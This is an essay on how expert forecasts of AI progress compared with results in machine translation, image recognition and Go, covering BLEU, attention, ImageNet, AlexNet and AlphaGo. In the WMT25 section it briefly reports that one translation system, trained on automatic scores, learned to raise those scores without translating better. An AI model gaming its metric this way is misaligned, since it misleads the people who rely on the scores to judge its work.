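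Suppose the reference is "the box was in the playpen" and the machine writes "the box was in the inkstand". The shares of the machine's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that also appear in the reference are 5/6, 4/5, 3/4 and 2/3, and their geometric mean gives a BLEU score of 0.76. "The toy chest stood inside the playpen" has the right meaning but scores 0 because it shares no three-word sequence with the reference. Such scoring errors partly average out over thousands of sentences, and BLEU was useful while systems were poor, but it is much less useful for telling good translations apart.

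Human raters can recognise a good paraphrase, but they are slow and often disagree. At the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs the field's main yearly comparison, most raters now mark each error as minor or major and then score the passage from 0 to 100.

### A network that reads and writes

In 2014 groups at Google and the University of Montreal published neural networks that translate whole sentences without a table of phrases. The first half of such a network, the encoder, reads the words in order and turns each one into a list of numbers. It also keeps another list, its state, which it recalculates after each word from the previous state and that word. The final state summarizes the sentence.

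The decoder starts from that summary and gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming first. The program picks a likely word and feeds it back in, and the decoder then gives probabilities for the second word. This continues until the program picks a marker that ends the sentence. For a source sentence x and a translation y₁, y₂, …, the network's probability is

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | y₁, x) × P(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x) × …

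Training adjusts the weights of both halves together to raise this product for translations that people have written.

The summary has the same size whether the sentence has five words or fifty, so long sentences came out badly. Later in 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio in Montreal removed this bottleneck with attention. Their encoder keeps a state hⱼ for every source word. Before writing each new word, the decoder gives every source word a relevance score eⱼ, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average c of the states:

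αⱼ = exp(eⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eₖ)

c = Σⱼ αⱼ hⱼ

With three source words and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the first word contributes most. The decoder calculates new weights for each word it produces, so it can use different parts of the sentence each time. It learns how to set the weights from the translations alone.

On English to French, attention raised the Montreal network's BLEU score from 17.8 to 26.8. An established phrase-based system scored 33.3 on the same test. Google's network without attention had reached 34.8, but only by combining five copies. In 2015 Minh-Thang Luong and colleagues at Stanford simplified the attention scoring and reported that attention added 5 BLEU points on English to German. By then, a forecaster who followed the field could see that neural networks were a promising rival to phrase-based systems, but it wasn't clear which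 would win.

### Google's switch and what 60% meant

In September 2016 Google announced a neural system with attention and began moving Google Translate to it. Bilingual raters saw translations of the same sentence side by side and scored each from 0 to 6. Google reported that the new system had cut translation errors by about 60% on average.

Google calculated that figure as the share of the gap between the old system and human translators that the new system closed, not by counting errors. From Chinese to English, the phrase-based system averaged 3.69, the neural system 4.26 and the human translations 4.64, so the neural system closed 0.57 of the 0.95 gap, or 60%. The sentences were isolated and fairly simple. Within those limits the improvement was large, and it came only two years after the first results of 2014.

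### The parity dispute

In March 2018 Microsoft announced that its system had reached human parity in translating Chinese news into English. It defined parity as no statistically significant difference between human ratings of the system's translations and of translations by people. The raters were bilingual crowd workers who scored one sentence at a time.

In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018), Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk had professional translators compare Microsoft's output with a human translation. When the translators judged the accuracy of single sentences, they preferred the machine in 50% of cases and the human in 41%, a difference that chance could explain. When they saw whole documents, they preferred the human in 52% and the machine in 37%. The machine translated each sentence separately, so it could give one person's name in two different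 forms, which readers can't notice if they see only one sentence at a time.

In *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018), Antonio Toral and colleagues found another flaw. Half of the Chinese test sentences were themselves translations from English, and translated text tends to be simpler than original writing. On sentences first written in Chinese, the human translations did better than Microsoft's. Professional translators also saw a wider gap between human and machine translations than other raters did.

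As with Microsoft's 2016 claim about speech recognition, the measurements were sound but the announcement was broader than the test. In 2018, machine translation matched human translation when crowd workers rated single news sentences, but not when professionals rated whole documents, so the date of this milestone depends on which test is used.

### The WMT results of 2025

WMT has since fixed most of these faults. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report that they used only texts originally written in the source language, gave the systems whole documents and hired professional annotators. They also selected harder texts where they had enough material.

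Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model, was in the top group for 14 of 16 language pairs, more than any other system. The human translation was in the top group for six of the 15 pairs that had one. These are some of the average scores out of 100 for translations from English:

| Into | Best machine | Human translation |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 83.4 | 70.5 |
| Chinese | 88.4 | 82.1 |
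| Czech | 88.7 | 84.5 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 77.0 | 78.5 |
| Estonian | 78.8 | 83.1 |
| Icelandic | 77.6 | 87.5 |
| Maasai | 9.8 | 9.6 |

Scores in different rows aren't comparable, because the raters differ. A machine's lead within a row doesn't mean that it beats every translator, because the professionals who produced the human versions didn't do the repeated editing that a published novel or a sworn translation gets. Raters also agreed little with one another in some languages, including Chinese.

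Machine translation was weakest in languages with relatively few speakers. Human translations into Icelandic and Estonian were still clearly better. The Maasai results can't be used to rank the translations, because raters gave nearly all of them, including the human one, scores close to zero. Transcribed speech was the hardest kind of text to translate, probably because it already contained speech recognition errors. Fiction scored highest, but the organisers had not selected it for difficulty, and raters who mark errors may overlook a flat style.

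Automatic scores were misleading in a new way. A system called Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first on them in all but one language pair, but human raters placed it well below the leaders in several pairs. Its developers had used such scores as a training signal, so it had partly learned to raise its scores without translating better.

### The forecast for 2024

In 2016, a few months before Google's switch, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers, in the first of their series of surveys, when machines would translate as well as a person who is fluent in both languages but has no skill in translating. Machines had to match that person on most types of text and in most popular languages, including difficult ones such as Czech, Chinese and Arabic. The median forecast was 2024.

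Nobody seems to have run that exact comparison, so the milestone has no agreed date. The WMT tests are more demanding because they compare machines with professional translators. By 2025 machines had surpassed those professionals in Czech and Chinese and come close in Egyptian Arabic. Machines therefore probably reached amateur level in the popular languages by 2025 at the latest. They can hardly have done so before 2018, when Microsoft's system was strong only on single news sentences. If so, the median forecast was at most about six years too late or one year too early, a good result compared with Dostert's three to five years and Bar-Hillel's "never".

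The remaining error was probably that forecasts were too cautious. Planned Obsolescence's *Language models surprised us* finds that language milestones in the 2016 survey came sooner than the experts expected, while milestones in games and robotics came later. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who had expected a humanlike mind to take hundreds of years, named improving translation among the developments that surprised him.

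### Bar-Hillel's argument against language models

A language model needs facts about the world to predict text well, because much of what people write depends on them. A model trained on text about children climbing into playpens and writers putting pens in their pockets can predict better if its weights reflect the difference in size between the two kinds of pen. It can learn such facts from the text, so nobody has to write the encyclopedia. The model doesn't store infinitely many facts about chairs, because it can learn to work out some of them as needed. Macklovitch (1995) stressed that translators need this kind of reasoning as well as the facts.

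Both conditions that Bar-Hillel set in 1953 have been met. A model with 200 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 3.2 trillion bits and learns their values in training. Bar-Hillel had outlined the solution, but in 1960 he dismissed the knowledge it would need as a chimera.

His own sentence is now a poor test, because so many articles discuss it that a model may have memorised the answer. Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) collected new sentences in *Last Translation Benchmark*. One example for translation into Czech is "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." The usual Czech word for nurse is feminine, but only men hold men's records, so these nurses must be men. Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used the feminine word.

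On the benchmark's evaluation set, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed about 42% of the items, the highest share among the 29 systems, and GPT-5.6 Sol passed about 32%. These percentages don't describe ordinary use, because contributors could submit an example only if nearly all of the systems they tried had failed on it. Easier tests are near saturation. For example, Cohere's *North Small Translate* (2026) calls a widely used test set from 2024 mostly "solved".

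Zouhar and colleagues also told models what each example was testing, which raised the average pass rate from 7% to 90%. Some of these hints gave the answer away, so the rise overstates what the models knew. But when the models had to write their own hints, the rate reached only 13%. So a model can often produce the right translation but does not notice that the sentence contains a trap.

Bar-Hillel was therefore right that translation needs knowledge of the world, but wrong that a machine could never acquire it. His practical advice has held up better. He recommended a human editor for any service that promises human quality, because such sentences sometimes turn up. They still do. Bar-Hillel didn't know how often, and the benchmark can't show it either.

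## Object recognition, from the Summer Vision Project to ImageNet

In 1966, the year of the ALPAC report, MIT planned to have its summer workers build a large part of a machine that could see. In *The Summer Vision Project*, Papert (1966) divided the job into programs that different people could write separately. The first would measure colour and texture at each point of a camera picture. Others would group similar neighbouring points into regions, trace each region's outline and divide the outline into lines and curves. The last would name the object by matching this description against stored ones, such as two parallel lines and two curves for the side of a cylinder.

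In July the system had to handle only balls, bricks and cylinders that didn't overlap, on a plain background. In August it was to move on to objects such as cigarette packs and batteries, and then to tools and cups. The schedule was far too short, since programs that could name everyday objects in ordinary photographs with few mistakes were more than four decades away.

### Why naming an object is hard

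A program receives a photograph as a grid of numbers, three for each point (red, green and blue). A 256-by-256-point photograph of a cat contains 196,608 numbers, and nothing marks which of them belong to the cat.

If a cat turns its head, the photographer steps to one side or someone switches on a lamp, most of the pixel values in the photograph change. Cats also differ from one another, so the pixel values for a black cat and a white cat may have less in common than those for a cat and a dog on the same sofa. A programmer could write a rule about pointed ears, but it would need another rule for finding an ear, and it would fail for a cat asleep with its head tucked in.

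### The cat and dog test

Microsoft researchers relied on this difficulty to design a CAPTCHA, a test that websites use to keep out automated programs. *Asirra* (Elson, Douceur and colleagues, 2007) showed users 12 photographs of cats and dogs and asked them to pick out the cats. People passed 99.6% of the time in under 30 seconds. The researchers expected that, "barring a major advance in machine vision", a program would have at most a 1 in 54,000 chance of passing.

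That is lower than the 1 in 4,096 (2¹²) chance of passing by tossing a coin for each photograph, so the estimate presumably includes extra safeguards that the designers added. They estimated that a vision program would pass about 0.2% of the time without those safeguards. They based this on a poll of vision experts, who thought a program would struggle to classify more than 60% of single photographs correctly, according to the description of the photo collection on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. At 60% accuracy, a program would get all twelve right about once in 459 tries (0.6¹²).

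In 2008, a year after the estimate, Philippe Golle of the Palo Alto Research Center showed that it was far too low. His program classified 82.7% of single photographs correctly and could pass 10.3% of the tests, about fifty times the designers' figure. *Machine Learning Attacks Against the Asirra CAPTCHA* explains that the program combined two support vector machines, a standard method for finding a boundary between two groups of examples. They used only colours and textures. Golle had not needed a major advance, so the experts had been wrong about what existing methods could do.

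In October 2013 the contest site Kaggle invited programmers to do better on the same kind of photographs. Its organisers still warned that the variety of "backgrounds, angles, poses, lighting" made the task difficult (BigDATAwire, 2013). Pierre Sermanet won with 98.9% accuracy (KDnuggets, *Deep Learning Wins Dogs vs Cats competition on Kaggle*, 2014). A program that accurate would pass about 88% of the 12-photo tests (0.989¹²), less often than people but far too often for a security test. The major advance had happened before the contest. Sermanet used a deep neural network already trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs (FastML, *Classifying images with a pre-trained deep network*).

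### Karpathy's forecasts and a comic about birds

In 2011 Andrej Karpathy, who became a doctoral student at Stanford, sorted 400 tiny photographs from the CIFAR-10 benchmark into its ten classes by hand and got about 94% right. The best program got about 80%. He noticed that the "bird" class mixed large and small birds, seen from any distance and angle, and thought the benchmark had too few training photographs to cover such variety. He expected programs to struggle to get above 80% and thought they might reach 85% to 90%. In 2015 he added a note to *Lessons learned from manually classifying CIFAR-10* (2011) that his forecast was "way off", because programs had reached 95%.

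His better-known forecast concerned a harder task. *The state of Computer Vision and AI* (Karpathy, 2012) discusses a photograph in which Barack Obama secretly presses his foot on a scale while a colleague weighs himself. To see why the people behind them are laughing, a viewer has to know how scales work, that the man can't see Obama's foot, and that people worry about their weight. Karpathy had no idea how anyone would collect data to teach a machine all this, and suspected that the machine might need a body and years of experience. He concluded that the field was "very, very far" from building one that could understand the scene.

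Karpathy published the essay on 22 October 2012, within weeks of the ImageNet result that changed the field. The result doesn't contradict the essay, because he was writing about understanding a scene and ImageNet tests only whether a program can name an object. He also gave no year, so his forecast is as hard to score as Pierce's "far away".

Two years later, many people still thought of naming objects as a research problem. In the xkcd webcomic *Tasks* (24 September 2014), a programmer needs a few hours to check whether a photo was taken in a national park, but asks for "a research team and five years" to check whether it shows a bird. Engineers at the photo-sharing site Flickr responded within weeks with a website that did both. They wrote in the launch post, Flickr's *Introducing*, that they already had the technology. Their vision team had spent about a year on a network that recognised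 more than 1,000 things, including birds.

The comic was therefore out of date when it appeared, but its estimate wasn't foolish. Flickr had a research team, and its network depended on several years of work by others. Flickr's engineers called it "definitely a hard problem", according to the fan page *1425* on explain xkcd. Ten years after the comic, Willison (2024), in *XKCD 1425 (Tasks) turns ten years old today*, called the bird check "trivially easy".

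The comic's hidden caption also retells the 1966 project, but says that Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI research at MIT, gave the whole problem to a couple of undergraduates. Papert's plan was less absurd. His memo names eleven other people, and the aim was to build only "a significant part of a visual system".

### ImageNet and its contest

Researchers at Princeton published ImageNet in 2009. They took categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. They then searched the web for photographs of each category and paid crowd workers to confirm what the photographs showed. By August 2014 the collection had 14,197,122 photographs in 21,841 categories.

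The organisers started a yearly contest in 2010. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes it in detail. Entrants trained their programs on about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes and then labelled new photographs whose correct labels the organisers kept secret. The leading earlier contest had only 20 classes and, in 2010, about 20,000 photographs.

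Each photograph has one official label, even if it shows a dog, a ball and a sofa. A program may therefore name five classes, and its answer counts as correct if the official label is one of them:

top-5 error = (photographs whose official label is not among the five guesses) / (all photographs)

A program that guessed at random would have an error rate of 99.5%.

Until 2012, the best programs looked for features that researchers had designed. SIFT, one of the most common, records how strongly the brightness changes in each direction within a small patch of the photograph. These numbers stay nearly the same if the light gets stronger. A program using SIFT combines the numbers from all patches into one long list, then learns from examples which weights separate the classes.

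This approach won in 2010 with an error rate of 28.2% and in 2011 with 25.8%. The best program of this kind in 2012 had 26.2%. The classes changed slightly between contests, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they show no sign of progress from 2011 to 2012.

Most vision researchers nevertheless believed in careful design by hand. According to *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017), a reprint of their 2012 paper with a new prologue, most assumed a network could never learn to classify objects in natural photographs from labelled examples alone. The leading vision conference had rejected a paper by the neural network researcher Yann LeCun and colleagues because a learned system gave no insight into how to design a vision system. The prologue is the winners' account of the dispute, but the methods entrants chose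 before 2012 are consistent with it.

### A convolutional network, layer by layer

The network that Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton entered in 2012, a year after deep networks had cut errors in speech recognition, is now known as AlexNet. It is a convolutional network, which means that its early layers consist of small filters that the program moves across the picture. At each position, a filter calculates

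y = max(0, Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ + b)

The xᵢ are the numbers under the filter, the wᵢ are its weights, and b is a constant. Training sets the weights and b. Suppose a filter has three weights, −1, 0 and 1, and b is 0. On three neighbouring points with brightness 10, 10 and 90, it gives 80. On an evenly lit wall, with brightness 50, 50 and 50, it gives 0. This filter detects edges where dark changes to light. If light changes to dark, the sum is negative and the result is again 0.

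AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters, each covering 11 by 11 pixels in three colours. The program moves them across a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, four pixels at a time, and records every result. Because the same filter works at every position, the network doesn't have to learn separately what an edge looks like in each part of the picture.

Sharing filters also greatly reduces the number of weights. Each filter has 363 weights (11 × 11 × 3), so the whole layer has about 35,000. The layer produces 290,400 results from 150,528 input numbers, so it would need about 44 billion weights if every result had its own weight for every input.

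After some of the layers, the network keeps only the largest value in each 3-by-3 neighbourhood of results. This step, called pooling, makes the exact position of an edge less important, so a small shift of the cat has less effect on the later layers.

The second layer applies 256 filters to the output of the first, so they can respond to combinations of edges, such as a corner or a stripe. Three more layers of filters combine these patterns. In a network like the one Flickr used, later layers might respond to beaks and wings.

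The last three layers combine the outputs of all the filters. They have 4,096, 4,096 and 1,000 units, and each of the final 1,000 gives the score for one class. The network turns these scores into probabilities with the same exponential formula that translation networks use for attention.

Training adjusts all 60 million weights to make the correct label more probable. When Krizhevsky and colleagues removed any one of the five filter layers, the network did worse, although each layer held at most 1% of the weights. Depth had mattered in the same way for speech recognition.

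### Why chips and labels mattered

LeCun and others had built convolutional networks long before, but deep networks needed more computation and more labelled data than anyone had at the time, as was also the case in speech recognition.

Graphics chips again supplied the computation. They suit convolutional networks because a filter repeats the same small calculation at thousands of positions, and the chips can do many of these calculations at once. Training AlexNet took five to six days on two gaming cards. Each card had only 3 gigabytes of memory, so Krizhevsky and colleagues split the network across both cards.

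A network with 60 million weights needs many labelled photographs because it can memorise a small training set. Collections such as CIFAR-10 had only tens of thousands. Even ImageNet's 1.2 million were too few, so Krizhevsky and colleagues made 2,048 heavily overlapping versions of each photograph by cropping it in slightly different places and mirroring some of the crops. They also used dropout, which makes memorising harder by switching off randomly chosen units during training.

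They ended their introduction by predicting that their results would improve if people simply waited for faster chips and bigger datasets. They were right, although better network designs also contributed to the later gains.

### The results from 2010 to 2015

These are the winning entries among those trained only on the contest's own photographs:

| Year | Winner | Approach | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|
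| 2010 | NEC | Hand-designed features | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox | Hand-designed features | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | Convolutional network | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | Convolutional networks | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | Convolutional network | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | Convolutional network | 3.6% |

People usually quote an error rate of 15.3% for AlexNet, against 26.2% for the runner-up, but Krizhevsky and colleagues used additional ImageNet photographs for training to get that result. Without them the lead was still almost ten percentage points, four times the improvement from 2010 to 2011. The lead was too large to be luck, since Russakovsky and colleagues calculated that chance could have moved either error rate by only about half a point. That doesn't settle whether it was a break with the longer trend.

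Other researchers quickly switched to convolutional networks, and the vast majority of entries in 2013 used them. By 2017 the winning error rate was 2.25%, and the organisers retired the classification contest, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

### Where the 5.1% human error rate came from

In February 2015 a Microsoft team reported an error rate of 4.94% in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015). It was the first published result below the human error rate of 5.1%, which was measured on one person, Karpathy.

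Karpathy (2014) recounts in *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet* that he had wanted a larger group of people to label the photographs. He considered crowd workers and paid students, then asked labmates at Stanford to try. They found it too hard to keep 1,000 classes in mind. Even when he cut the list to about 100 plausible classes per photograph, their error rates were as high as 13% to 15%. So he practised on 500 photographs and labelled 1,500 more himself, at about one a minute. GoogLeNet's error rate on the same photographs was 6.8%. A second person, who practised on 100 photographs and labelled 258, had an error rate of 12.0%.

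The 5.1% is thus one person's result on 1,500 photographs. Sampling error alone makes it uncertain by about 1.1 percentage points either way, and Microsoft's network beat it by less than 0.2 points. Karpathy wrote in 2015 that "human accuracy is not a point" but depends on effort and expertise. He thought a group of dedicated experts might reach 3% error.

People with less practice do much worse. AI Impacts gave the task to five untrained people for *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image classification* (2020). They got between 74% and 89% right, with a median of 81%. AlexNet passed that median in 2012, three years before networks passed Karpathy.

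Karpathy and GoogLeNet also made different kinds of mistakes. About 37% of Karpathy's errors came from confusing similar animals, which is easy to do in a contest with 120 breeds of dog. Another 24% came from not realising that the right class was on the list. Few people would call either kind of error a failure of vision. GoogLeNet was better at dog breeds, but about a fifth of its errors were on small or thin objects, such as an ant on a stem or a quill in someone's hand, and Karpathy made no errors of that kind. Photo filters, drawings and plush toys also misled the network more often than they misled him.

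The Microsoft team warned that its result did not mean that machines were generally better than people at recognising objects. Even so, *Eval Factsheets* (2025), a proposal for documenting AI tests, still gives 94.9% as the human ceiling on ImageNet, though the winner of the 2017 ImageNet competition scored 97.75%.

### New photographs

Contest scores measure performance on photographs collected the same way as the training set. Piekniewski (2016), in *Just how close are we to solving vision?*, ran two leading networks on video from a street and an office corridor, and argued that vision was not solved. This was one person's informal trial, but larger studies soon supported it.

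In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues at Berkeley built a new test set, following the original procedure for collecting photographs as closely as they could. Networks allowed one guess per photograph, instead of five, were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new set than on the old one. The ranking of the networks hardly changed. This suggests that the drop didn't come from researchers tuning their networks to the old test photographs over the years, because the most heavily tuned networks should then have lost the most accuracy. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder and that even a small change made the networks much less accurate.

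In 2020 Vaishaal Shankar and colleagues, including Recht, trained five people on the 1,000 classes and tested them on both sets. Unlike the networks, the five did about equally well on the old and new photographs. Only the newest networks matched the best of the five.

ObjectNet, which Andrei Barbu and colleagues at MIT published in 2019, changed the photographs much more. They asked crowd workers to photograph household objects at home, from specified angles and in unusual places, such as a chair lying on its side or a hammer on a bed. On the 113 classes shared with ImageNet, the networks' accuracy fell by 40 to 45 percentage points. The networks had evidently learned to rely on typical angles and backgrounds. Networks that do this can still win a contest if nearly all its photographs show objects in their usual positions.

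### What newer models can do

Much of this loss disappeared when developers changed the training data. In 2021 OpenAI published CLIP, a network that learned from 400 million captioned pictures from the web. It classifies a photograph by choosing the class name that fits best. On ImageNet, the standard benchmark, CLIP and an older network trained on ImageNet itself were both 76% accurate, but on ObjectNet CLIP got 72% right and the older network got 33%.

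In 2025, Meta's largest Perception Encoder, a later network of this type, got 85% right on ImageNet, 80% on Recht's photographs and 88% on ObjectNet. Choosing among ObjectNet's 113 classes is easier than choosing among 1,000, so the higher score doesn't mean its photographs are easier to recognize. The gap between ImageNet and Recht's photographs is smaller than in 2019 but hasn't closed.

General language models that accept pictures have also moved towards what Karpathy thought distant. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it showed the model explaining a visual joke about a phone with a bulky old monitor cable plugged into it. OpenAI chose the example, so it is weak evidence of how often the model would succeed. Still, the demonstration came less than eleven years after Karpathy's essay, and the model had no body or years of lived experience. Karpathy's own example is no longer a fair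 test because, as with Bar-Hillel's pen, people have explained it online many times.

Such models can fail on much simpler questions when a picture contradicts what is usually true. For *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), An Vo and colleagues altered pictures of familiar things, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo or an extra leg to an animal, and asked five leading models of early 2025 to count these features. The models counted correctly in the original pictures but were right only 17% of the time on average in the altered ones, and most of their wrong answers were the usual number. Developers have since replaced these models, so the percentage may be out of date. The error is almost the reverse of what Pierce expected of machines, because the models had plenty of knowledge about logos and animals and relied on it even when the picture showed something else.

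## Go, forecast in 2014 to be ten years away

Go is a stricter test of expert foresight than speech, translation or vision, because an expert gave a specific number of years and people had been measuring the strength of Go programs for decades. In the game, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. They capture stones by surrounding them, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

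In May 2014 Wired asked Rémi Coulom, who wrote the strong Go program Crazy Stone, when a machine would beat a top player without a handicap. Coulom guessed about ten years and added that he didn't like making predictions. His guess was far more optimistic than a forecast printed in the New York Times in 1997, quoted in Wei's *Notch one more for computers*, that it might take a hundred years. A machine did it in March 2016, 22 months after Coulom's guess.

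### Why the search that won at chess fails at Go

A chess program tries each legal move, each reply to it, and so on for several moves. It scores the positions it reaches and works backwards, assuming that each side picks its best move. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion this way in 1997.

A chess player typically has about 35 legal moves and a Go player about 250. Looking four moves ahead therefore means considering about 1.5 million sequences in chess (35⁴) and 3.9 billion in Go (250⁴). Go games also last longer. Silver and Hassabis (2016) estimate in *AlphaGo* that Go has more than 10¹⁰⁰ times as many possible sequences as chess.

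Positions are also hard to score in Go. A chess program can get a rough idea of who is ahead by adding up the pieces, counting nine points for a queen and five for a rook, for example. In Go all stones are worth the same, and whether a group of them survives may depend on a fight that hasn't started. If the scores are inaccurate, searching deeper doesn't help much. According to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, faster processors had little effect on Go programs between about 2000 and 2006, while chess programs kept using them to look further ahead.

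Coulom found a way round the scoring problem in 2006. His program finished the game from a given position with random moves, many times over, and counted how often each side won. Random play is terrible Go, but the winner of a finished game is easy to determine, and the share of wins says something about the position. Coulom combined this with a search that spends most of its time on promising moves, and called the method Monte Carlo tree search. A common version next tries the move with the highest value of

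wᵢ/nᵢ + c √(ln N / nᵢ)

Here nᵢ is the number of times the program has tried move i, wᵢ the number of wins that followed, N the total number of tries and c a constant. Suppose c is 1 and one move has won 60 of 100 tries, while another has won 5 of 10. The first scores 0.82 and the second 1.19, so the program tries the second move again. That move has won less often, but ten tries are too few to dismiss it.

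ChessBase's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol history in the making* divides the history of Go programs into the periods before and after this invention. Programs could then use more processors, because many machines can play random games at once.

### How AlphaGo worked

AlphaGo, built by Google's AI company DeepMind, kept the tree search and added two convolutional networks, the kind that had won the ImageNet contest. AlphaGo's networks processed the board much as the ImageNet networks processed a photograph.

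The policy network gives each possible move a probability. DeepMind trained it on 30 million moves from games between strong human players until it predicted the human's move 57% of the time, up from a previous record of 44%. The network then played against earlier versions of itself, and training made moves from games it won more likely and moves from games it lost less likely. This made it a much better player than the version that only imitated people.

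The value network estimates who will win from a given position, an ability earlier Go programs had lacked. DeepMind trained it on games the policy network had played against itself, using only one position from each game. Successive positions in a game are nearly identical and have the same winner, so a network trained on whole games tends to memorise the results.

During a game, the search picks moves to explore by a rule of roughly this form:

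Q + c × P / (1 + n)

Q is the average result of the move so far, P the probability from the policy network and n the number of times the search has tried the move. If P is 0.40 for one move and 0.01 for another, the first starts with a bonus forty times as large, and its bonus stays larger until the search has tried it about forty times. The program therefore ignores most of the 250 moves unless the likely ones turn out badly. To evaluate a new position, it averages the value network's estimate with the result of one quickly played game. When the search ends, the program plays the move it has tried most.

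AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue. Silver, Huang and colleagues report in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* that it won 99.8% of its games against other Go programs. In October 2015 it played the European champion, Fan Hui, behind closed doors and won all five formal games, though Fan won two of the five informal games, which allowed less time per move. DeepMind announced the result in January 2016. In March AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, whom Silver and Hassabis called the top player of the past decade, and won four games to one (Science News, *Year in review*, 2016).

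### What the trend would have given

Handicaps allow comparison of programs with people long before a program can win an even game. The weaker side starts with extra stones on the board, and one stone is worth about one amateur grade. These grades run from 30-kyu for a beginner up to 1-kyu, then from 1-dan upwards. Professionals have their own dan grades, which are much closer together. The website computer-go.info treats a professional 9-dan as equal to an amateur 9-dan, and counts a handicap of n stones as n − ½.

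The table shows a few well-known games on that scale. The source for the two handicap wins of 2012 and 2013 is a history of AlphaGo from the publisher O'Reilly.

| Year | Program | Opponent | Handicap | Result for the program | Implied strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Handtalk | Three trainee professionals | 11 stones | Won two of three | About 6-kyu |
| 2012 | Zen | Masaki Takemiya, 9-dan | 4 stones | Won | About 5½-dan |
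| 2013 | Crazy Stone | Yoshio Ishida, 9-dan | 4 stones | Won | About 5½-dan |
| 2015 | AlphaGo | Fan Hui, 2-dan | None | Won 5–0 | Above 6½-dan |
| 2016 | AlphaGo | Lee Sedol, 9-dan | None | Won 4–1 | Above 9-dan |

From 1997 to 2012, programs gained about ten stones, or 0.7 a year. They needed three and a half more to reach 9-dan. At the same rate they would have got there in about 2017, or in 2018 counting from 2013, when Crazy Stone still needed as large a handicap as Zen had. Progress was faster after 2006, so extending that faster rate gives an earlier date. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita, another Go programmer, extended the trend and predicted that programs would overtake people in four years. He was off by one year, according to *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (Brundage, 2016).

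So the trend supported a date between about 2015 and 2018, and Coulom's guess of about 2024 was too late even on the evidence available before AlphaGo was known. The trend rests on few games, played on very different hardware. ChessBase also notes that one professional who gave Crazy Stone four stones was 65 years old, so the programs of 2012 and 2013 may have been weaker than the table implies. Coulom had reason for caution too, because progress had slowed since 2011. As with speech recognition in 2010, a forecaster had to decide whether a few flat years were a pause or the end of the trend.

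AI Impacts has measured how many years ahead of trend various inventions were. The finished case studies listed in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) include chess programs but not Go. Chess programs never jumped more than ten years ahead of trend between 1984 and 2018. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, Grace (2020) finds that Go programs took more than thirty years to get from beginner level to beating every human player. She puts the end of that period in 2017, when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player. Even measured against 2017, Coulom's guess was seven years too late.

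### How much was hardware and money

Part of AlphaGo's lead came from resources no earlier Go project had. Brundage found no other program that ran on more than about 36 ordinary processors. AlphaGo used 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips against Fan Hui. Its team had 15 to 20 people, while one or two people worked on Facebook's rival program.

DeepMind's tests show how much AlphaGo's strength depended on hardware. They used Elo ratings, in which a player with a 400-point lead is expected to win about ten games in eleven. With 48 processors and one graphics chip, AlphaGo was rated at about 2200, only slightly above Crazy Stone and Zen. With 1,920 processors and 280 graphics chips, the same algorithm was rated well above 3000. With a lead of 800 points, the larger version would be expected to win 99% of games against the smaller.

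Hardware can't be the whole explanation. The largest version of Facebook's program used 64 graphics chips, eight times as many as the single-machine AlphaGo that beat nearly every rival, yet it reached only a solid amateur 5-dan. Facebook's program had fewer ordinary processors, so the comparison isn't exact. AlphaGo's policy network could also compete with the best existing programs without any search. Other programs were improving too. Programmers had begun using convolutional networks in late 2014, and in January 2016 an experimental version of Zen with neural networks briefly reached 7-dan on a Go server.

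I think the investment was harder to foresee than the algorithm. Yamashita's trend line was based on what small teams achieved on modest machines, so it couldn't predict that Google would put a large team on the problem. But about a year before the announcement, game AI specialists at a meeting had generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or a similar company could speed up progress, according to one of them cited in Brundage's essay.

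### Who expected what

DeepMind's paper described a win over a professional as "previously thought to be at least a decade away", and much of the press repeated the claim. Brundage knew of no systematic survey supporting it. In early 2015 he had asked Michael Bowling, whose group had essentially solved a form of two-player poker, how long superhuman Go would take, and Bowling said five years at most. In July 2014, two months after Coulom's guess, *Go-bot* (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, 2014) suggested that random playouts might let computers "finally master" the game, but gave no date.

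Adrian's *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human* (2015) opened on the forecasting site Metaculus on 22 December, after the Fan Hui match but before the result was announced. Forecasters gave it a 30% chance, and the news raised that to 90%, according to *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021). Even before the news, 30% for a single year was a fairly bold forecast. If the chance stays the same every year, 30% a year means an even chance within two years, while an even chance within ten years would need only about 7% a year.

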